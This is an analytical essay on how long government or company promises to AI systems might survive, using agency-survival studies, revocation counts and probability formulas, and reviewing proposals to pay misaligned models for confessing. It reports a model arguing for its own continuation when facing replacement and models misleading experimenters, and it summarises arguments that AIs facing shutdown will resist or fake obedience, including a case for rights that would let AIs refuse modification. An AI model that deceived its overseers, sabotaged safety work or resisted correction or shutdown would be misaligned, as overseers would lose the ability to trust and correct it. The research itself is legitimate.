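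A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounted for about 23% of all the revocations in the original data. It cancelled more than 360 orders that the White House called "obsolete or inactive". Counting those revocations would exaggerate how often presidents break their predecessors' commitments.

Recent presidents have revoked orders much faster than the long-run average suggests. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Joe Biden reversed 62 of Trump's in 100 days, by K&L Gates's count, and Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's actions on his first day back in office. These counts are not strictly comparable, partly because the 78 actions included documents other than executive orders. Still, a yearly risk of 1.1% looks too low for a contested order signed today.

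### Federal agencies

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's official manual to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of these, 251 (59%) had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62%, which does not match these counts. An agency counted as terminated if the government abolished it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. The US institute would not count as terminated under this rule, because it stayed inside NIST when its name and task changed.

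An agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government. The risk was highest when one party had created the agency while controlling both branches and the other party later controlled both. Lewis estimated that this more than tripled the risk. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by executive action.

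A change of party control can end an agency. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and closed it in 1995, soon after Republicans won control. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) report in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the party's leaders justified the closure as a budget cut, but that many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care. The office lasted 23 years, long enough to oversee the full term of a 20-year promise made in 1972, but not of one made in 1980.

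Carpenter and Lewis also tested an older theory that agencies are most at risk when they are new and become safer with age. They reanalysed 398 of the agencies, leaving out temporary ones, and found a median survival time of 12 years. The risk of closure started low, rose, and later fell. They put the peak at five years after an agency's creation in their abstract, but at 12 in their conclusion. They explain the delay by arguing that politicians learn about agencies mainly through occasional scandals and failures, and wait for more evidence before acting because closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse.

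The US institute was three years old in November 2026, so on either estimate the years when it was most likely to be abolished were still to come. An office set up to keep a 20-year promise would have to survive the same period.

Unexpectedly, agencies were less likely to close when the budget deficit was large, which Carpenter and Lewis attribute to the short-term cost of closing them. But their data cover only legal endings. They acknowledge that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead" while it still exists in law, though they think this is rare and often comes before a formal closure. Stored weights could be permanently lost before that formal closure.

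### Does independence make an agency last?

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) tested whether agencies last longer when Congress limits the president's control over them. Using data on 416 agencies from the same period, he estimated how each feature affects the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the expected lifetime by *e*^*b*, other things being equal.

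| Feature of the agency | Coefficient | Expected lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Law limits how many leaders may come from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Exempt from the normal White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |

These features often occur together. For a commission created by statute, with fixed terms and a limit on members from one party, the combined coefficient is 1.39, which implies an expected lifetime about four times that of an agency with none of those features. The estimate is rough because only 23 agencies had the party limit and the evidence that fixed terms help agencies last is weak.

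A new majority that dislikes an agency could repeal the law that makes it independent, but Lewis argues that it seldom wants to, because an agency's decisions tend to be closer to what Congress prefers when the president has less influence over it. Congress is also usually the body that would have to close the agency. If Lewis is right, an independent office guarding a promise to an AI would be fairly safe from a hostile president but much less safe from a hostile Congress.

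The political support that wins an agency its independence, rather than the independence itself, may be what keeps the agency alive. Lewis partly accounts for this by controlling for each agency's type of work and whether it began under divided government, but has no direct measure of support from the people each agency served. An agency can also survive but lose its independence. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that new presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, even though its members serve fixed terms.

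### Programmes and laws

A promise also depends on the programme that pays for it and the law behind it. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that federal programmes were often restructured or terminated after Congress created them. The study covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes changed or ended more often when control of Congress passed from one party to the other.

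According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, programmes in the study had a 4% to 5% chance of being altered or ended in each of their first ten years, and a 1% chance of being ended outright. About 15% of programmes ended within 20 years, and those that survived their first decade were much more likely to continue unchanged.

On these figures, Congress altered three or four programmes for every one it ended, and between 60% and 66% of programmes would reach their tenth year without being altered or ended. For a promise with exact terms, such as keeping one model's weights and later running it, the risk of alteration matters as much as the risk of termination, because a programme could keep its name and budget but lose the duty to run the model.

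In a 2008 study, Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan examined the amendment and repeal of major laws. They argue that complex laws are more likely to change because their effects are harder to foresee, and that divisive laws give later majorities a reason to reopen them. A follow-up project asked whether Congress can use particular tactics to make a law last, according to a grant summary on Grantome. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who wrote *Congress in Reverse*, found that the chance of repeal rises for some time after the president signs a law. The risk for agencies also rises early on.

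A guarantee to an AI would therefore probably have a better chance of lasting in a short statute that both parties supported than in a section of a large, disputed AI bill.

### Organised beneficiaries

Many scholars think public bodies survive because the people they serve defend them. The theory is plausible, but these studies hardly test it. Carpenter and Lewis explain that testing it would require measuring each agency's support from interest groups in every year, a total of more than 6,500 observations.

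Lewis describes related advice from Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell for countries such as Britain, where a new majority can easily change the law. Politicians who want a policy to last there can deliver its benefits early, spread them widely, and organise the people who receive them. A government could do some of this to protect a promise to an AI. It could immediately start paying part of the reward in yearly instalments to a charity the model favours. The charity would come to rely on the payments and fight to keep them, but it would have little reason to care whether anyone preserved the model's weights.

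### Why lenders trusted the English Crown after 1688

In North and Weingast's account, English public debt had several of these protections. Parliament had to consent to any change in a loan's terms, and it set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new loans, so lenders did not have to rely on whatever money was left over. The king also lost much of his power over judges. If he ignored the new limits, he risked being deposed, as James II had just been.

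This arrangement could have moved the danger from the king to Parliament. North and Weingast argue that Parliament did not rule alone either, because the Crown and more independent courts limited what it could do. Breaking a commitment therefore required the cooperation of people with different interests, some of whom would lose money as a result.

That answer is still open to Stasavage's objection about partisan interests. The evidence from borrowing is also less clear than it looks, because England badly needed money for its war with France during most of the nine years in which its debt grew so fast. The growth shows that people were willing to lend, but some may have done so because the government offered good terms.

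The most useful part of the English settlement for the 20-year promise may be the taxes set aside for interest. A government could similarly put the full cost of storage into a separate fund on the day it made the promise, so that a later government would have to seize the money rather than just leave it out of a budget.

### The running example over five elections

A simple formula shows how much the odds depend on politics. Let *c* be the chance that control of the government changes hands at an election, and *r* the chance that the new government then revokes the promise. The promise ends at that election only if both happen, which has a chance of *c* × *r*. If every election carries the same risk, independently of the others, the chance that the promise survives *n* elections is:

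(1 − *cr*)^*n*

Twenty years include five US presidential elections. The table gives the results for two values of *c*.

| Chance that a new government revokes (*r*) | Survival if *c* is 0.5 | Survival if *c* is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 8% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *r* for a promise to an AI. The White House changed party at six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024, which gives the 0.67. Biden reversed 62 of Trump's 219 orders, which implies an *r* of at least 0.28, close to the middle row. A 77% chance of surviving 20 years is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 1.3%, not far from the 1.1% in Thrower's data, so the top row resembles the record of an average executive order. The bottom row is closer to an order that the next president has campaigned against, as Trump did with Biden's order on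 AI.

The protections the studies identify would change different parts of the formula. If only a new statute could cancel the promise, an opponent would need Congress as well as the presidency, so *c* would be lower. If *c* were 0.2 and *r* stayed at 0.6, the promise's chance of survival would rise from 17% to 53%. Organised beneficiaries would instead lower *r*, by giving a government with the power to revoke the promise more reason not to.

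A model might be unable to predict whether a promise made to it would become controversial. If it assigns equal probability to an *r* of 0.1 and an *r* of 0.6, it should average the two survival rates, which gives 47%. Putting the average *r* of 0.35 into the formula would give only 38%. The first figure is higher because a promise that survives the first change of government is more likely to be uncontroversial. This may also partly explain why programmes that last a decade tend to continue.

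The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a government never breaks its own promise. If a government that stays in power has a 5% chance of revoking the promise before the next election, the promise's chance of surviving falls from 77% to 68% when *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1.

All these figures measure only formal survival. They leave out recasting and attrition, so the chance that the model receives what it was promised must be lower. If a fifth of the promises still formally in force had lost their substance, the 77% in the top row would fall to 62%.

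## Government and company guarantees to AI systems compared

No government appears to have promised an AI system anything. Researchers have proposed several kinds of deal with misaligned AIs, and Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights unless the law requires it to delete them. Any company's promise therefore depends partly on the state. A government's own promise might not last longer, because governments can change the law. But a government could make a company's promise more durable by enforcing it or by keeping a second copy of the weights.

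### Proposals for deals with misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's proposal concerns misaligned models that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The developer is likely to replace such a model soon with a more capable one, whose goals may well differ. The model therefore has little to gain from hiding its misalignment, and it could help the developer by admitting it, ending its sabotage of safety research or pointing out security flaws. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. The model could direct some of the spending once the developer had checked part of its work. Most of the money would stay invested until people could judge the model's conduct properly.

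With the foundation, the model has to trust trustees, rather than the developer, to pay it after it has helped. A trustee who cares about the job has none of the developer's motive to withhold payment. Redwood Research admits that the law may not strictly require trustees to serve an AI beneficiary, so it would also choose trustees for their character.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies even more on particular people. The developer signs a separate contract with each of several people the model has named. Because a contract normally has to bind both sides, each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person if the model behaves as required and would spend the money acceptably. Each person then promises the model to use the payment as it asks. A court would enforce the contract but not the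 promise to the model. In a later comment, Nardo wrote that most of the scheme's credibility would come from these people's habit of keeping their word rather than from the contracts.

One reader of the proposal asked what would stop the developer from bankrupting the people who held the contracts, or settling quietly with them. Another suggested paying the money to an escrow agent at the start, so that the people who judge whether the model has earned it never hold it.

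Negotiating is also risky for the model. Redwood Research notes that humans may learn its secrets during the talks, while the model by default forgets that the talks happened. *Agenda*, an essay proposing infrastructure for trading with partly misaligned AIs, suggests a "negotiation box". Each side would send an AI delegate into a secure environment, and only the outcome would leave it. The outcome could still reveal information, since a generous settlement hints that the other side had a strong position. *Agenda* also observes that organisations have a poor record of keeping promises when the stakes are high enough to tempt them.

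A model may doubt that there is any deal at all. Developers often test models on invented scenarios, so a model that receives an offer of payment for a confession has good reason to suspect another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes three policies to deal with this:

- **No deception about deals:** researchers would not stage fake versions of situations in which a real deal might take place.
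- **An honesty string:** the company would choose a piece of text and always tell the truth when it was present. It would stop outside users from entering that text.
- **Compensation:** the company would make up for harm that a model suffered by helping, especially if someone had misled it. To be able to do this years later, it would have to save the weights and ideally the prompts as well.

An AI system would find a promise in a statute somewhat easier to believe than a company's promise, because a statute produces debates, news reports and court filings that would take a lot of work to forge in full. But the system's training data would also include the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the broken treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche, which are evidence that a government may not keep its commitments.

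Even with perfect trust, the model's terms may exceed what the human negotiators can give, or the negotiators may be unable to check whether it has done its part. A confession backed by evidence is easier to check than a promise never to attempt a takeover, which is among the hardest things to check.

### What the experiments have found

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tested whether an offer would stop the model Claude 3 Opus from misleading experimenters. They let it object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, the model accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections directly to Fish.

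The result suggests that some models respond to an offer that their developer can fulfil easily and immediately. It is weak evidence of how they would respond to a promise due in 20 years, and training may simply have led the model to respond as it did when invited to object.

*Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a funding proposal on the grant platform Manifund, reports a less successful attempt, in which incentives did not make current AIs any better at auditing other models for misalignment. A model that already tries its hardest at auditing cannot offer more effort in return for an incentive, but a model with a secret can choose whether to reveal it, so this result may have little bearing on confessions.

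Neither account mentions a comparison between a company's promise and a government's. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could keep the offer the same and change only its source, such as a developer, a trustee with a contract, a federal agency or a statute. They could also vary the wait from a week to 20 years, and remind some of the models how governments had treated earlier commitments. They would have to keep every promise to avoid damaging the trust they were measuring, so the government versions would need real officials to take part.

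### Legal rights for AI systems

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) states that AI systems are not currently legal actors with rights and duties of their own, as companies are. Some American states have passed laws to keep it that way. In 2022 Idaho ruled out personhood for AI, animals and features of the environment. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI. These laws would stop a model from holding a contract in its own name in those states. They probably would not stop a human trustee from holding a contract that required somebody to store the model's weights, because the trustee would be the legal party.

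In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue that the law should let highly capable AIs make contracts, own property and bring some basic claims for injury. They start from a conflict between humans and an AI that pursues goals they do not share. Humans want to switch off or retrain the AI. The AI expects this and has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to act quickly. Threatening to punish the AI does not deter it, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

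In their view, a legal right not to be switched off would not end this conflict. Such a right benefits the AI only by making humans worse off, so humans cannot credibly promise to respect it, especially as AIs become more capable. Contracts are different because both sides gain from each exchange. If humans and AIs expect many more exchanges, each side has more to lose by attacking the other.

The 20-year promise does not fit this argument well. Once the model has described its goals, storing its weights is much more like respecting a right not to be switched off than like trading, because humans pay for the storage and receive nothing further. Salib told Transformer that an AI that exposes itself as a villain invites its developers to modify it or withhold it from use, and so takes no part in later cooperation. The prospect of future trade would then give the least protection to a model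 that had confessed and retired. Its best protection would be humans' wish to keep trading with newer models that knew how it had been treated.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, goes further than Salib and Goldstein and would make deleting a digital agent a crime. AIs would also own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. She argues that control cannot last, because a capable AI threatened with destruction will learn to fake obedience and humans will not stay ahead of it forever. She answers the fear that AIs would use these rights to prepare a takeover by arguing that many separate AIs would benefit from the arrangement and would help stop any that broke it.

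That reply works only if there are several powerful AIs with a reason to defend the system, so it would not help a single retired model today. The rights would also make mistakes harder to correct. One commenter on Nardo's proposal objected that an AI with property rights in its own "body" could refuse any change to it, which would defeat most methods of control. Sekatskaya wants to forbid changes without the AI's consent. But if a model disclosed that it was dangerous, its developer would probably want to study and alter a copy at once.

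A legislature that grants AI systems legal rights could also repeal them. Salib and Goldstein leave out political rights because they think these are probably unnecessary for reducing the danger. But in the past, property rights have given weak protection to people who couldn't vote, as the tribes found when Congress overrode their treaty.

### Anthropic's promise to keep model weights

Anthropic has already made part of the 20-year promise to its own models. It published the commitment in November 2025 and restated it with some changes two months later in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave.

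| Term | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All public releases, and future models in significant internal use | Models that Anthropic has deployed or used significantly inside the company |
| Duration | At least as long as Anthropic exists | As long as Anthropic exists, with an effort to find a way to continue afterwards |
| Exceptions | None stated | "Extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete the weights |
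| Later use of retired models | Exploring ways to keep some available to the public | Hopes to revive them if that would be right for the model |

The exception for legal requirements adds little, since a company would have to obey a valid order even if it hadn't said so in advance. "Extreme cases" is broader, because legal orders are only one example and Anthropic decides what else counts. Anthropic changed the wording without needing anyone's vote. The January text also improved the promise by addressing the period after the company ceases to exist.

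The commitment still stood in December 2026, when Anthropic's list of current and former models, *Model deprecations*, referred to "long-term preservation of model weights". According to that list, the company had retired eight models since it made the promise. Customers can no longer use most of them and have no direct way to confirm that their weights exist. The clearest exception is Claude Opus 3, which the company retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users. Its continued use is good evidence that somebody still has the weights and knows how to run them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also describes how the company gave the model a weekly newsletter after it said, in an interview before its retirement, that it wanted to share its thoughts. The company has not promised to do these things for every model.

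This policy creates a problem for the bargain in the running example. Anthropic promises to store every model it has released, however that model behaves, so an offer of ordinary storage gives the model no reason to disclose anything. Disclosure might even leave the model worse off, if officials or the company decided that a model with dangerous goals was an extreme case. To encourage disclosure, Anthropic would have to offer something extra, such as a payment, another chance to run, or an enforceable contract without the open-ended exception.

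Storing a model may also leave some of its preferences unmet. Anthropic reported that, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially when the new model did not share its values. Storing the old model does not preserve those values in its replacement.

### What a government would add

A state's most obvious advantage is its age. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a 20-year promise made in 2026 would have to last four times as long as the company had existed. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the buyer of its assets might see no reason to keep old models. The American and British states will almost certainly still exist in 2046. But states act through agencies, and those that Carpenter and Lewis studied had a median survival time of only 12 years. Without a statute that passed the duty to a successor, a government guarantee might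 last no longer than the agency responsible for it.

Governments can raise taxes, so they are less likely than a company to run out of money. This matters little for storing a model's weights, because Anthropic calls preserving them low-cost, but it matters more for a promise to run the model again. Anthropic reports that the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, and a struggling company would probably cut that expense early. A government could pay it more easily, but would still have to choose to do so in each budget.

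A government's power to punish others for breaking their promises is a stronger advantage. Fining a company for deleting weights doesn't require the government to restrain itself or spend much money. The European Commission's AI Office can already make some commitments by AI companies binding, though only those about complying with the AI Act. A similar law for promises to AI systems would give a developer a reason to keep its word after receiving the disclosure. It would also make the developer's original offer more convincing.

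Courts would also help. A trustee might find it easier to sue a developer than the government, because Congress can withdraw the government's consent to be sued. But the gold clause rulings suggest that Congress might find it harder to lawfully cancel a government contract than a private one.

Divided powers would help a model only if it had allies in a body that could block changes to the guarantee, and a misaligned AI would probably have few. A commenter on Nardo's proposal suspected that no major government would accept the idea of paying AIs to cooperate. A developer has a clearer practical interest in its reputation than a government does, because it will want help from its next model, and that model may learn from its training data how the company treated the last one. Redwood Research thinks humans have so far been building a good record in deals with AIs and urges them not to spoil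 it. A government that gave a guarantee to only one model in 20 years would have much less reason to care about this kind of reputation.

A change of leadership or ownership can threaten a company's guarantees, just as an election can threaten a government's. Directors leave, investors lose patience and rivals buy each other, with no fixed timetable or public campaign to warn anyone. However, a new government may have won votes by attacking its predecessor's promises, while few people would buy an AI company in order to delete its archive.

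An AI has no vote in a government or a company. Some users' attachment to Claude Opus 3 was part of the reason Anthropic kept it running, and a company can respond to a few thousand devoted users more easily than a national legislature can. But a model that had admitted to plotting against its developer might lose most of its supporters.

### The odds when a company depends on the state

A company's promise to preserve a model's weights holds only if the company honors it and the government never forces the company to delete them. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend a model already on the market. The order showed how quickly officials can override a developer's plans, though it did not require Anthropic to delete anything.

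Let *f* be the chance that the company keeps its promise for 20 years if the state leaves it alone, and *s* the chance that the state does leave it alone. Two results from the earlier survival formula can serve as illustrative values, 44% for *f* and 77% for *s*. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the weights survive is:

*f* × *s* = 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 34%

The risks may not be independent. A frightening accident could turn both the company and the government against old models at once. Shared causes like this raise the combined figure, to at most 44%, because more of the failures happen in the same possible futures. The figure could also be as low as 21% if the company tended to fail in the futures where the state held back.

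A promise that a government makes in its own name is exposed to the same risk of state hostility. If a state comes to want the weights destroyed, they are lost whether they are in a company's data centre or a public archive. Let *p* be the chance that a public office would look after the weights properly for 20 years if the state never turned against them. The chance that the government's promise survives is then *p* × *s*. Because the company's chance is also multiplied by *s*, the government's promise is more durable only if *p* is greater than *f*, meaning that the office is a better caretaker than the company. The state's greater age is not enough to show that it is.

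The two could also act as backups for each other. Suppose the company and a public office each hold a copy, and each has a 44% chance of looking after it. At least one copy survives, if the state allows it, with a chance of:

*s* × [1 − (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)] = 0.77 × (1 − 0.56 × 0.56) ≈ 53%

Enforcement would have a similar effect. If the threat of a fine raised the company's reliability from 44% to 70%, the combined chance would be about 54%. Neither measure can raise the combined chance above 77%, because neither protects the model from the state.

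A government's involvement could also make the promise less likely to be kept. If the company needed an official's approval each year to keep storing the model, the promise would also depend on that approval. A second party improves the odds if it can carry out the promise alone, but lowers them if the promise can't proceed without it. All these numbers are invented, but this conclusion does not depend on them.

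### Which remedies would have helped

The earlier cases give a rough test of the measures that might protect a guarantee to an AI.

| Remedy | A failure it might have prevented | Where it would have fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that imposes a duty, plus a contract | The end of Order 14110 on Trump's first day | Colorado's legislature replaced its own AI law |
| People with enforceable rights | The halt to the US institute's public reports, if outsiders had held a contractual right to them | Perry could sue over his gold bond but recovered nothing |
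| Assets in trust | Congress's decision to hold back part of the money for the tribes' land | The government took gold coin out of private hands by law |
| Several jurisdictions | The White House's hold on British testing, if Britain had already had a copy of the model | American sanctions hurt Iran although the five other powers stayed in the agreement |
| Quick completion | The loss of accounting benefits promised to savings banks over as long as 40 years | Regulators chose those benefits because they had too little cash to pay at once |

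A statute could stop an agency from deleting the weights, but only if it required the agency to keep them rather than merely allowing it to. A later Congress could still repeal the statute, so a separate contract with a human trustee could require the government to pay if that happened, following the savings bank decision. A permanent fund covers most court judgments against the US federal government, so the trustee would not usually need Congress to vote the money. Such a statute would be hard to pass, since Congress has not yet given even the government's own AI testing institute a founding law.

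**People with enforceable rights** would have to remain willing and able to use them for two decades, so Nardo's use of several people makes sense. If each of five people independently had a 60% chance of still being alive, loyal and able to sue after 20 years, there would be a 99% chance that at least one remained. Each could also name a successor. In a federal court they would need a concrete loss of their own, because Congress cannot simply authorise anybody to sue. A contract could deal with this, and with Perry's problem of proving what he had lost, by fixing in advance a reasonable sum that the rights holder would receive if somebody deleted the weights.

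These people would also need a way to check that the weights still existed. One method uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file is altered. Before the handover, the trustees could combine the weights with each of 240 random numbers, calculate a hash for each combination, and keep the hashes secret. Once a month for 20 years, they would send the storage office one of the random numbers and ask for the matching hash, which the office could not calculate if it had lost the file. The test would reveal unreported loss or damage within weeks, though it would not show whether anybody could still run the model.

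**Assets in trust** protect the part of the promise that money can pay for. An independent trustee would hold the money for storage. A later government could still seize it, but the US Constitution requires compensation when the federal government takes private property. Ordinary trusts need a beneficiary who can go to court. But the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, permits a trust for a purpose without a human beneficiary and lets an appointed person enforce it. The standard version limits such trusts to 21 years, which is just long enough for the running example.

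Keeping copies in **several jurisdictions** could greatly improve the odds that at least one survives, if the risks in each were independent. If each copy had a 34% chance of surviving, those odds would be 56% with copies in two countries and 71% with copies in three. Countries influence each other, so the true gain would be smaller. Export controls such as the AI Diffusion Rule could also make it harder to send copies abroad.

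More copies would also give thieves more opportunities to steal the weights of a model known to be dangerous. The trustees could encrypt the weights and divide the key among three countries so that any two could unlock them. But this helps only if each country is fairly reliable. If each had a 77% chance of keeping its part of the key, the chance that at least two did would be 87%. If each had a 34% chance, it would be 27%, which is worse than relying on one country with a complete copy.

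**Quick completion** reduces the need for all the other measures. At a 5% yearly risk of breach, a reward due after one year has a 95% chance of arriving, compared with 36% for one due after 20 years. If the model received half the reward's value after one year and half after 20, the expected value would be about 65% of the full reward. The reward would then have to be worth about one and a half times as much as silence, instead of nearly three times as much if all of it were due after 20 years.

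The people making the offer have good reasons to delay payment. A misaligned AI might use an early payment to cause harm, and its help may be hard to assess at the time. *Making deals with AIs* describes proposals to pay models only after far more powerful AI arrives, when it should be easy to check whether they cooperated. One reader of Nardo's proposal thought too much could go wrong with a payment as early as 2029. Nardo agreed that AIs should not control large resources until the world was much safer, but was happy to give $100 to a malaria charity at a model's request to set a precedent.

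A developer could therefore pay early for whatever it can check early, in a form that is hard to misuse. For example, it could donate to an established charity on the day it confirms that the model's evidence is genuine. The developer would still have to provide 20 years of storage and the chance to run again in later years, and a model might care about those parts most.
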